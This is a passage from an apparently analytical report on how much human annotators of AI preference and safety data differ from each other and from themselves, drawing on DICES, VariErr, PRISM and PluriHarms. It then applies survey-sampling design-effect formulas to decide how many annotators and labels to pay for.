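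They then calculated two measures from each group's scores. The first is whether the share of items that the trained annotators call unsafe rises with each step from 0 to 4. The second is how well the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones. Using both helps distinguish a shift in scores from erratic use of the scale. In a simulation with 30 annotators and 1,000 items, shifting some scores downwards barely affected the first measure but reduced the second. Giving severe items random scores above 0 reduced the first but barely affected the second.

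Judged against the trained annotators' guidelines, East Asian and Latinx groups did worst on the first measure but about as well as others on the second. They could tell harmful images from harmless ones, but their finer distinctions did not follow the guidelines. Judged against the rest of the crowd, Black groups did worst on both measures. So the same people can appear responsive or unresponsive depending on whose judgement is the reference.

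These results are for pooled scores, so they don't show that every person in a low-scoring group responded weakly to severity. If some members find an image harmless and others find it very harmful, the group's most common score can be erratic even when each member is consistent. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups and suggest choosing the most responsive annotators within each group. That keeps the balance between groups, but it could remove people who disagree with the reference for good reasons.

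### Why the VariErr result reverses

How researchers define an error can change which source of variation looks most important. Chew and colleagues show this with VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers in writing. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each answer and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written it.

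The researchers first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, the label with the most approvals in the second round. They then counted it as an error only if the annotator later rejected their own answer and explanation. The last column of the table converts the annotator variances into error rates for annotators one standard deviation below and above the middle.

| What counts as an error | Item variance | Annotator variance | Error rate, lower to higher annotator |
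|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 14% to 23% |
| Annotator later rejects their own answer | Near 0 | 1.41 | 2% to 21% |

Suppose two annotators label a pair of sentences "follows", two label it "neither", and all four stand by their answers two months later. If an error is any label that differs from the consensus, two of them must be wrong. Contested items therefore produce many errors, which makes the items look like the main source of variation. Most of those errors, including both in this example, disappear when an error is instead defined as a label the annotator later rejects. The remaining variation reflects how readily each person rejects their own earlier work.

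The effect of ambiguity fits this explanation. On ambiguous items, annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher, and their odds of rejecting their own answer were about a third lower. The first result follows partly from the definition of ambiguity, because an item counted as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it.

The annotator variance of 1.41 measures differences in how often people reject their own answers, not differences in how they label. Another model predicts whether one annotator would approve another's answer. In that model, the variance between the people judging was 1.16, but the variance between the people whose answers they judged was only 0.02. The four annotators produced answers of similar acceptability and differed mainly in how strictly they reviewed them.

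The consensus model also has a "trial" variance of 0.05, which reflects a change in the scoring rule, not within-annotator noise. Nobody labelled the sentences twice for this model. Instead, each original label received two scores, one for matching the consensus and one that also took into account whether the annotator still accepted the explanation.

Adding the fixed noise variance of a logistic model (π²/3, or about 3.29) puts the two results on a common scale. Annotators then account for roughly 2% of the variance in errors against the consensus and 30% of the variance in self-rejection. Planning a labelling budget requires the correlation between the labels themselves, which neither figure measures. A company that used 0.02 as its annotator correlation would see little reason to hire more people, but with 0.30 it would see a strong reason.

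Four annotators are also too few to estimate the variance between annotators well. With four annotators, the calculation used earlier for a pilot of three gives a 95% confidence interval from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. The interval is 0.03 to 1.25 for the consensus result and 0.45 to 20 for self-rejection. Because these ranges overlap, the apparent difference in annotator variance is uncertain. The change in item variance is better supported because it is estimated from 500 items.

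### Learning annotators' habits

A weak tendency that is hard to see in one label can be obvious across many. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same four VariErr annotators in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. Pairs of annotators agreed moderately, with Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.41, and the annotators had different habits. For example, one chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often.

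The researchers trained a classifier to identify the annotator from a numerical representation of an answer and its explanation, after removing some of the influence of the sentences themselves. It identified the right person from one answer 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When they averaged 50 answers from the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. As in the made-up ratings earlier, averaging leaves mostly the annotator's general habits. Most of the habits here concern how people write explanations, so the result is not evidence that their preferences differ as strongly.

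Models can exploit annotators' individual habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets in which crowdworkers had written the questions or sentences. A few workers wrote much of the material, and one wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Giving BERT, an early language model, the identity of each example's writer raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on the other two datasets were under two percentage points, and one could easily have been due to chance.

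They also tested BERT on annotators whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each of the five sets of new annotators than on random splits of the same size. Results were mixed for CommonsenseQA and for MNLI, a collection of more than 400,000 sentence pairs. To check whether some annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved up to 30% of a person's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that person's examples hardly changed for MNLI but rose sharply for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so difficulty alone could not explain the drop on those two datasets.

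This contrast supports larger pools, but only loosely, because MNLI also had far more examples and spread them more evenly among its annotators. Preference labelling also differs from writing examples, because people who write examples leave traces of their style in the text, while people who choose between two responses usually don't. A reward model can't identify annotators from text they didn't write, so it will tend to learn the average habit of the pool. If a few people supply most of the labels, that average will mostly reflect their habits. Projects such as PRISM are an exception because annotators write their own prompts, which could let a reward model link writing style to preferences in responses.

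### Demographic groups and individuals

If most stable differences followed age, gender or ethnicity, a company could cover them by hiring a few people from each group. In one DICES conversation that seems to support this idea, a user writes about looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators.

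A pool with no Black annotators would badly underestimate how many people find this conversation unsafe. But annotators within each group also often disagree. Two randomly chosen Black annotators would disagree about whether it is unsafe 42% of the time, two White annotators 46%, and one of each 56%. Group membership accounts for about 12% of the variance in these two groups' labels, even though the researchers chose the example to illustrate a large difference.

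Across the whole dataset, ethnicity alone had no clear effect on ratings, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did. For example, the estimated likelihood of an unsafe rating was 53.5% lower for East Asian women than for White men. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection to the model raised the variance explained from 58.8% to 60.4%. Demographics could explain more of the variance than this increase suggests, because the model without them already had a separate baseline for every annotator, which included any effect of that person's age or ethnicity.

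A better figure is 28%, the share explained by the measured characteristics in the second model. But those characteristics included the phase, and the phases differed in their conversations as well as their annotators. The researchers found some of their largest differences between phases, so demographics probably account for well under 28%. The direct way to measure their contribution is to check how much the variance between annotators' baselines shrinks when demographics are added to the model.

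The image ratings show a similar pattern. Mishra and colleagues measured agreement within and across groups on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Black annotators had one of the larger gaps, with agreement of 0.26 among themselves and 0.23 with everyone else. For women, the figures were 0.25 and 0.24. Members of Generation X agreed slightly less with one another than with other people.

*Who and What?* provides a stricter test using datasets of harmful language. Its models include a baseline for each annotator and each text, along with demographics, attitudes and hundreds of features of the wording. The models pull small or uncertain effects towards zero, and the researchers count an effect only if its 90% interval excludes zero. By this standard, no annotator characteristic had an effect of its own on offensiveness ratings by 262 people in the POPQUORN dataset or on hate-speech ratings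 by 1,385 people in the MHS dataset.

The POPQUORN paper had found demographic effects, but its analysis had no baselines for individual annotators. Each person gave about 50 labels, so without a personal baseline, one unusually severe woman in her sixties counts as 50 separate pieces of evidence about women in their sixties. Chance differences between a few people can then look like reliable differences between groups. But a method that shrinks small effects can miss real ones, so the new result does not prove that demographics have no influence.

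Some characteristics did matter for particular kinds of text. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment had little effect on the youngest annotators' ratings, but it raised older annotators' ratings, and the effect grew with age. A pool without older people would miss this pattern, which is a good reason to recruit across groups. Hiring one person from each group is still a poor substitute for a larger pool, because that person's labels will mostly reflect the individual rather than the group.

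## Inconsistency within annotators: the evidence

Researchers measure annotators' agreement with themselves far less often than their agreement with one another, as Shvets observes in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026). Citing Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), Shvets adds that measuring self-agreement helps to separate inconsistency from real differences in how people label. Results so far range from almost perfect self-agreement to agreement not far above chance, and most come from tasks other than preference labelling.

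### Repeated labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, both described earlier, collected true repeats. Two other studies each followed a single expert. Shvets reports on a reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, such as "disruption" or "return". In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a linguist marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, whose stock phrases came up again in later rounds.

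| Task | Annotators | Gap between the labels | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two responses | 10 | 3 days | 68% |
| Rating the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5 | 8 | At least 12 items | 67–79% identical, all within one point (24 repeats per scale) |
| Naming the function of each part of a myth | 1 | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.17–0.29 |
| Placing the boundaries between those parts | 1 | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.47–0.73 |
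| Marking Latin grammar | 1 | Weeks or months | 99–100% |

Annotators seem to repeat their own labels most consistently when rules determine the answer. Even the Latin result is an upper bound, as its author points out, because stock phrases are the easiest to label the same way twice. The reader who labelled the myths had also devised the seven functions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the low agreement there. The changes weren't random either. In two of the myths, the reader labelled much the same sequence of functions each time but often started a function one step earlier or later, and kappa counts every line in between as a disagreement.

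Only the first row concerns preferences between AI responses. Its ten annotators agreed with themselves 68% of the time, so they disagreed with themselves 32% of the time. Two people drawn at random from a large pool disagree on a binary choice at most half the time on average, because 2p̄(1 − p̄) is never more than 0.5. If these ten people are typical of such a pool, the stable share from the pilot's formula is at most 1 − 0.32/0.50, or 36%, and noise accounts for at least 64% of the disagreement.

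The 68% figure can't apply to every project. InstructGPT's screened annotators disagreed with one another in 27.4% of comparisons. By the same formula, people can't, on average, contradict themselves more often than they contradict each other, so these annotators contradicted themselves at most 27.4% of the time, and the rate may have been much lower. How often people contradict themselves depends on how close the responses are in quality, so a company can't use the 68% to plan its own budget.

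The similarity ratings suggest the opposite. Two different annotators were more than one point apart in 21.9% of comparisons of overall similarity, but none of the 24 repeated ratings changed by that much. By this measure, annotators clearly differed more from each other than from themselves. With only 24 repeats, though, the true rate of such changes could be up to about 12%, in which case the stable share would be a little under half. The repeats also came only a dozen or so items after the originals, so people may still have remembered their answers.

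When more time passes between labeling rounds, changes in an annotator's labels that come from learning can look like noise. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies this learning directly by comparing people's labels on the same texts before and after the main round of work. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retesting can itself make people careless, distracted or lax through tiredness.

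### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched existing datasets for inconsistency instead of collecting new repeat ratings. They used numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this test, 19.9% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

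Some of the examples are hard to explain as taste. One PRISM participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and 15. The overall rates are much weaker evidence, because most of the pairs used to calculate them were not repeats.

In PRISM, the search produced 136 inconsistent pairs. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the responses were identical in only 65. So in more than half of the pairs, the annotator gave different scores to different responses, which is what annotators were meant to do.

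An appendix gives a far higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations, each opening with up to four models answering one prompt. Four responses make six pairs, so the opening turns alone contain up to 48,066 pairs of different responses to an identical prompt, which could account for most of the pairs in the appendix. If items were matched by prompt only, these pairs were counted as similar, and the 54.9% mostly reflects how often people could tell one model's answer from another's.

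Earlier drafts reported the share of annotators with at least one inconsistent pair (91% in PluriHarms and 27% in PRISM), but that share rises with the number of pairs each person has. With seven pairs each and a 35.7% chance of inconsistency per pair, about 95% of annotators would have at least one inconsistent pair even if everyone were equally consistent. The appendix instead reports the median annotator's rate of inconsistent pairs, which is 36.7% in PluriHarms and 56.4% in PRISM. Using the median keeps a few annotators with many pairs from dominating the result, but it doesn't correct for how the pairs were chosen.

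PluriHarms contains no repeats, since each of its 100 participants rated each prompt once. Similar prompts in it may also differ in harm by design, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 variants of each seed prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two per seed. Ghafouri and colleagues found only seven pairs similar enough to use, and judged that four of them differed in harm. In one, the first prompt is a question about how a school records grades, and the second is about which personal details it holds on its pupils.

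On those four pairs, 106 of the 392 responses rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. The appendix classes these as consistent, yet they make up 44% of the 240 cases behind the 35.7% figure. (The main text defines the category differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the average scores.)

The other three pairs ask for the same thing in different words, so they come closer to a retest. Here 16.7% of responses differed by more than 30 points:

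| Pair | People | Average scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The most extreme case came from the reactor prompts, where one person rated one wording 100 and the other 0. But the average also fell by 15 points, so many people reacted to the wording in the same direction, which independent noise wouldn't cause. The security pair is clearer evidence of noise. Its two averages are almost equal although 20 of the 90 people moved by more than 30 points, so the movements cancelled out, as noise would. Personal readings of the two wordings would cancel out too. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because Li and colleagues' data exclude people who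 failed attention checks. The security pair is good evidence that harm ratings can be very unsteady in the middle of the scale, but it is only one pair of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them (57%), which they call a non-attitude, and had constructed a preference on the spot in 14. They attributed four cases to mistakes about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. The 57% isn't an estimate of how many labels lack a real preference, as the researchers acknowledge, because the 44 cases were included only because their scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers also classified cases partly by their content, reasoning that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting, so it's unsurprising that all 18 cases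 of generic content were classified as non-attitudes.

The 44 cases may not all be repeats on separate occasions, either. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model side by side, and short replies could easily be identical. (The three scores for the greeting can't all come from one such screen.) Participants also moved a slider without seeing its number, so small differences mean less, and the same reply can deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

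### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The most widely applicable claim in PluriHarms is that inconsistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If these findings hold, discarding inconsistent annotators would also make the labels stricter. That would affect any project that screens or weights annotators by self-agreement, as the software in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) can do.

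"Inconsistency" has a different meaning in this part of the paper, however. The researchers sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of their ratings of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across random prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity, and someone who notices the difference will have a higher ratio than someone who doesn't.

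Two people who would both repeat every rating exactly could still have very different ratios. A strict person might give 90 to any prompt that touches on a harm theme and 10 to everything else. This person's ratings never vary within a theme, so the ratio is 0. A lenient person might give 90 only to the worst prompts, which are spread evenly across the themes, and 10 to the rest. This person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts, so the ratio is about 1. The lenient person therefore looks more "inconsistent", although neither person's ratings are noisy. The real correlation could arise in the same way, and we can't tell how much of it does without repeated ratings.

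Filtering also appears to have a smaller effect than the abstract suggests. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves of the pool, so dropping one half moves the pool's average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

To count flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper doesn't show how its 18.6% figure was calculated, but the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts. If the figure is that sum, it mixes the effect of removing inconsistent annotators with the effect of removing consistent ones.

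Even the 11.3% needs a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which the paper doesn't provide. PluriHarms was built around borderline prompts, with 64% meant to fall in the middle of the harm scale, and five different people could easily reach a different verdict on many of those. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not test whether retraining a reward model on the filtered labels would improve it.

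Whatever the ratio measures, removing people who score high on it would have left a stricter pool of annotators. A company that wants to know what the public thinks should check whether its quality filter has the same effect.

### Annotator state

The calculations so far treat noise as independent from one label to the next, but tiredness and mood can affect many labels in a row. The noise variance in the pilot's made-up ratings is 30. Suppose 5 of that comes from how a person feels during a session and 25 from independent slips. If someone labels 100 items in one session, noise contributes 5 + 25/100 = 5.25 to the variance of their average, compared with 0.30 if all the noise were independent. Spreading the same 100 labels over ten sessions reduces the contribution to 5/10 + 25/100 = 0.75.

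Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could shift the state of many annotators at once, meaning their current emotions, attention and self-control. Their main example is people who read distressing material for long periods and, under the strain, come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

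It could bias the labels. If a fraction f of labels come from people in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall probability becomes

p̄ = p₀ + f · δ

With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a response that people would otherwise choose 50% of the time is chosen 53% of the time. This happens even if the annotators are independent. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only measures the wrong value more precisely. The fitted gap between the two scores grows by 0.12. In the ideal solution of the training objective, this raises the chatbot's odds of giving the favoured response by a factor of e^(0.12/τ), or about 3.3 when the penalty for drifting, τ, is 0.1.

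Shared conditions could also make annotators' labels vary together, so each extra person adds less information. If annotators share conditions in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation is between different people who share conditions, unlike the annotator correlation ρ, which is between one person's labels.

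All of this is a proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk took no measurements of annotators, and they chose the values of f, δ and the correlation for illustration. Their evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that people who compare chatbot responses suffer the same strain, or that it changes their choices. Testing this directly would require records of what each annotator had read and when, which companies rarely publish. Their planned pilot examines the emotional style of models' outputs, so it couldn't establish that annotators' states caused that style.

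Some indirect evidence suggests that timing matters. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators agreed almost perfectly on tweets they had all labelled within a minute of one another (kappa 0.98). When their labels were more than a day apart, kappa was 0.33 lower. Changes in the annotators' states could produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Annotators spread their work over more days in the later batches, when they were under academic pressure, and agreement was lower in those batches. People who label the same tweet within a minute may also be working side by side.

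If the proposal is right, hiring more people for the same shift at the same site would help little, and collecting labels on different days and from different suppliers would help more.

### Which kind of variation is larger

When one response is clearly better, stable differences between annotators and noise within them are both limited. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time, so two annotators would disagree with each other at most 25.5% of the time on average, and with themselves no more often than that. Nobody repeated these comparisons, so the 25.5% can't be divided between stable differences and noise. For closer choices, results from the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that noise is larger.

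Differences in strictness between annotators and inconsistency within them both appear to be large in contested judgements of harm. A fifth of annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points on the security prompts. We don't know which source of variation is larger for a single label. For a person's average over 150 labels, as in PluriHarms, strictness almost certainly matters more, because independent noise in each label would need 150 times the variance of strictness to contribute as much.

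The clearest evidence of stable differences between annotators comes from expert safety review, although again no one rated the same response twice. Psychiatrist C gave so many responses a 2 for boundaries that, on a second rating, C could have changed their mind at most 14% of the time about whether a response deserved a 2, whereas A and C disagreed about this 92% of the time. This calculation works only because C's scores were so lopsided. On scales where the psychiatrists' scores varied more, noise could explain much more of the disagreement.

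None of the preference or safety datasets described so far measures both kinds of variation on the same people and items. PluriHarms and the last phase of DICES are crossed but have no repeats, and PRISM has accidental repeats but no items that several people judged. Adding repeats to a new project is cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 500 repeats add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project with 10,000 labels. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person if the aim is to measure individuals.

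## Dividing a fixed budget between people and labels

Once a company has run a pilot to measure how much annotators differ, it can calculate what it would gain from each way of spending its budget. The mathematics comes from survey sampling, where researchers have long had to choose between visiting more villages and interviewing more people in each one.

### The variance of an average label

Suppose the company wants to know the average label that a population of annotators would give across a large collection of items. In an average of B labels, the annotator effects come from only A people and the item effects from only N items, while every label brings its own remainder (the annotator's reading of the item, plus noise). If nobody labels an item twice, the variance of the average in a balanced plan is:

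annotator variance ÷ A + item variance ÷ N + remaining variance ÷ B

With the variances from the pilot's made-up ratings (15, 30 and 55), the three ways of spending 12,000 labels described earlier compare as follows:

| Plan | Annotators | Items | Remainder | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people, one label per item | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.0046 | 0.015 |
| 40 people, one label per item | 0.3750 | 0.0025 | 0.0046 | 0.382 |
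| 40 people, four labels per item | 0.3750 | 0.0100 | 0.0046 | 0.390 |

With one label per item, the variance is 26 times as large for 40 people as for 2,000. Nearly all of the variance with 40 people comes from differences between annotators, so having them label twice as many items would reduce it by only 1%. Spreading the original 12,000 labels over 80 people would almost halve it. However many labels the 40 people give, the variance can't fall below 15/40, or 0.375.

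The number of items imposes a similar limit. With these variances, a crossed design like that of *PluriHarms*, with 100 people and 150 prompts, would have an item term of 30/150, or 0.20, which recruiting more people would not reduce. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* describes the same limit in psychology experiments with crossed designs, where the chance of detecting an effect typically stays below 100% however many participants are added.

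### From an average label to a reward model

A reward model has to learn more than an average label, but the same limit applies to what it learns. Take the weight that annotators put on length, which in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.3 for every 100 words. If most choices are close and the two responses differ by about 100 words, the variance of the estimated average weight is roughly:

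variance of the weight between annotators ÷ A + 4 ÷ B

The 4 appears because a choice near 50:50 has a variance of 1/4, which is also the amount of information it carries about the weight. Forty people labelling 300 pairs each would give a standard error of 0.051, compared with 0.019 for 2,000 people labelling six each. With five people, the standard error would be at least 0.13 however many pairs they labelled. On the necklace question, where the responses differed by 303 words, an error of 0.13 would change the estimated preference for the longer response from a true 50% to about 60% or 40%.

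In *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials*, Raudenbush and Liu (2000) derived a formula of this kind for trials that test a treatment at several sites, such as clinics or schools. Sites correspond to annotators, participants to labels and the treatment to the feature. With four sites, adding participants raises the chance of detecting the average effect only up to a limit below 100%, but adding sites has no such limit. They also warn that the average becomes less informative as the effect varies more across sites, because a treatment with a small average benefit may do harm at some of them. Similarly, a precise estimate of the average weight annotators give to length could hide a group who want short answers.

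Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, extend the argument from one weight to a whole reward model. They put an upper bound on the gap between the model's error on its training labels and its error across the population of users. When the pool is large, the main part of the bound is proportional to:

√[(variance between annotators + variance within annotators ÷ m) ÷ A]

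The variances between and within annotators both describe the model's prediction error. Collecting more labels per person shrinks only the variance within annotators, so with a fixed number of people, the bound stays above zero no matter how many labels each person gives. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a new person drawn at random from the population.

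A bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't predict it. In simulations, Barreto and colleagues created synthetic annotators who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, and trained a reward model that could adapt to individual users. As they expected, the model predicted the choices of 500 new synthetic users more accurately when more annotators had labelled the training data.

### The design effect

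Survey statisticians summarise the cost of a small pool in a single number. If every label is on a different item, the variance formula becomes:

variance of the average = (total variance ÷ B) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance that B labels from B different people would have. The part in square brackets is the design effect, a term the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965, according to the UN Statistics Division. Dividing B by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent labels.

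Suppose ρ is 0.05. If 20 people provide 20,000 labels, each gives 1,000, and the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The 20,000 labels are then equivalent to about 390 independent ones. If 1,000 people give 20 labels each, the design effect is 1.95 and the labels are equivalent to about 10,300 independent ones. However many labels the 20 people provide, the effective number can't exceed A/ρ, which is 20/0.05, or 400.

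These figures change how existing datasets compare in size. HH has roughly 169,000 comparisons from 115 people. PRISM has about 28,500 from 1,500 people, if we treat its median of 19 per person as an average. If ρ were 0.05 in both, HH would be worth about 2,300 independent labels and PRISM about 15,000. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured ρ in either dataset. It also covers only how well each dataset measures the average tendency of the people it was drawn from. A reward model could still learn more from HH about which answers are correct.

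The formula also assumes that everyone does the same amount of work, as Lynn and Gabler point out for surveys. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people give 110 labels each and the other 900 give ten each. The total is still 20,000, but the effective number drops from 10,300 to about 4,800. The calculation is the same except that m becomes the sum of the squared workloads divided by B, which is 65 here. If one person supplies 24% of the material, as one writer did for OpenBookQA, the annotator term can't fall below its value for about 17 equally busy people, no matter how many others contribute. Capping each person's labels is an easy way to avoid this.

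A project has a different ρ for each thing it measures. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, 1975) stresses that each variable in a survey has its own design effect. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) reports average values of ρ over 48 surveys, ranging from 0.01 for wanting to delay the next child to 0.22 for medically delivered births. In preference labels, ρ could be close to zero for factual accuracy and much larger for tone.

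Interviewers are a closer parallel to annotators than villages are, because each interviewer can influence many answers. Their design effect may exceed that of geographic clustering, according to guidance from the University of Michigan. Zins and Burgard warn in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* that researchers who confuse the two effects may pay for more respondents when they need more interviewers. A company makes the same mistake if it orders more labels from the same people because an estimate is imprecise.

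A company that has kept annotator identifiers can estimate ρ from an old project. It repeatedly resamples whole annotators to estimate the variance of the average, then divides this by the variance that independent labels would have. The result is the design effect, and ρ is (design effect − 1)/(m − 1). This requires items to have been assigned to annotators at random. In PRISM, annotators chose their own topics, so a high ρ could reflect their prompts as well as their tastes. *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?* raises the equivalent problem in surveys, where answers to one interviewer may resemble each other because of who agreed to take part.

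### Adding the cost of recruitment

If new annotators cost nothing to recruit, one label per person would be the most precise plan. To include that cost, let c_a be the cost per annotator and c_l the cost per label, so that a budget C pays for A = C/(c_a + c_l × m) people. Substituting this into the variance formula, again with one label per item, gives a variance proportional to:

(c_a + c_l × m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

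Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on m. The term c_l × ρ × m rises as each person does more work, because the budget then covers fewer people. The term c_a × (1 − ρ)/m falls, because the recruitment cost is spread over more labels. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at:

m* = √[(c_a ÷ c_l) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

Aliaga and Ren use this formula to decide how many women to interview in each area, and credit the underlying solution to William Cochran's 1977 textbook *Sampling Techniques*. The formula doesn't include the total budget, so a company with twice the money should hire twice as many people and give each the same amount of work.

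Suppose the budget is $20,000, each annotator costs $20 to recruit and each label costs $1. If ρ is 0.1, m* is √(20 × 9), or about 13. The table compares this plan with hiring 20 people, and then repeats the comparison for a ρ of 0.01:

| ρ | People | Labels per person | Total labels | Worth in independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 606 | 13 | 7,878 | 3,580 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 980 | 19,600 | 200 |
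| 0.01 | 312 | 44 | 13,728 | 9,600 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 980 | 19,600 | 1,820 |

When ρ is 0.1, the company that hires 20 people gets two and a half times as many labels as under the best plan, but only about an eighteenth of the information about the average. When ρ is 0.01, the best pool is half as large and hiring 20 people yields about a fifth of the best plan's information, so 20 is still far too few for estimating the average at these prices.

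Recruiting too many people also wastes money. With ρ at 0.1, the same budget could pay for 952 people to give one label each or 100 people to give 180 each. The second option yields 18,000 labels, but both options are worth 952 independent labels.

Between these extremes, the exact number of labels per person matters little. If the company asks for 25 labels per person instead of 13, the confidence interval becomes only 5% wider. Planning for a ρ of 0.01 when the true value is 0.1 makes it about 18% wider. Aliaga and Ren found something similar in surveys in Ethiopia and Haiti, which had interviewed more than twice the best number of women per area and had confidence intervals 9% and 11% wider as a result. A rough estimate of ρ is therefore enough to choose a plan, provided it isn't wrong by orders of magnitude.

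A reward model's weight on a feature has its own best value of m. For the weight on length, (1 − ρ)/ρ becomes 4/0.09, where 0.09 is the variance between annotators. The same budget would then be best spent on 400 people who label 30 pairs each. All these plans are designed to estimate an average as precisely as possible. Raudenbush and Liu show that measuring how much an effect varies across sites usually takes more observations per site, so a company that wants to know how its annotators differ should ask each of them for more labels.

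### Larger pools with less training

The calculation assumes that the 600th recruit works as carefully as the 20th. This may be wrong, because a company can train and supervise 20 people much more closely than 600. Little direct evidence shows how large the difference is. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) observes that few studies have examined the trade-offs between more annotators, more annotations and more training samples. None of the studies covered so far in this report compares a small, well-trained pool with a large, briefly trained one on the same items.

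Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the 606 people make more errors than the 20, but the extra errors are independent. The part of the variance that doesn't come from annotator differences could be about 40 times as large in the pool of 606 before the 20 people gave a more precise average. Independent noise is therefore a poor reason to prefer the small pool.

A shared bias is a much better reason, because averaging over more people doesn't remove it. If the 606 people share a bias that the 20 have learned to avoid, the large pool loses its advantage once that bias reaches about 7% of a label's standard deviation. For a choice near 50:50, that is only 3.5 percentage points. Untrained annotators could easily favour long answers by that much when the policy tells them to ignore length.

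Carelessness can produce such a bias too. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe annotators who give a considered answer with probability θ and otherwise pick at random. If 70% of people prefer the longer response and θ is 0.8, 66% of the labels will favor it, because random answers pull the result towards 50%. That four-point error would make the 606 people less accurate than 20 careful ones. But it wouldn't change which response is preferred, so it matters less to a company that only wants to rank responses.

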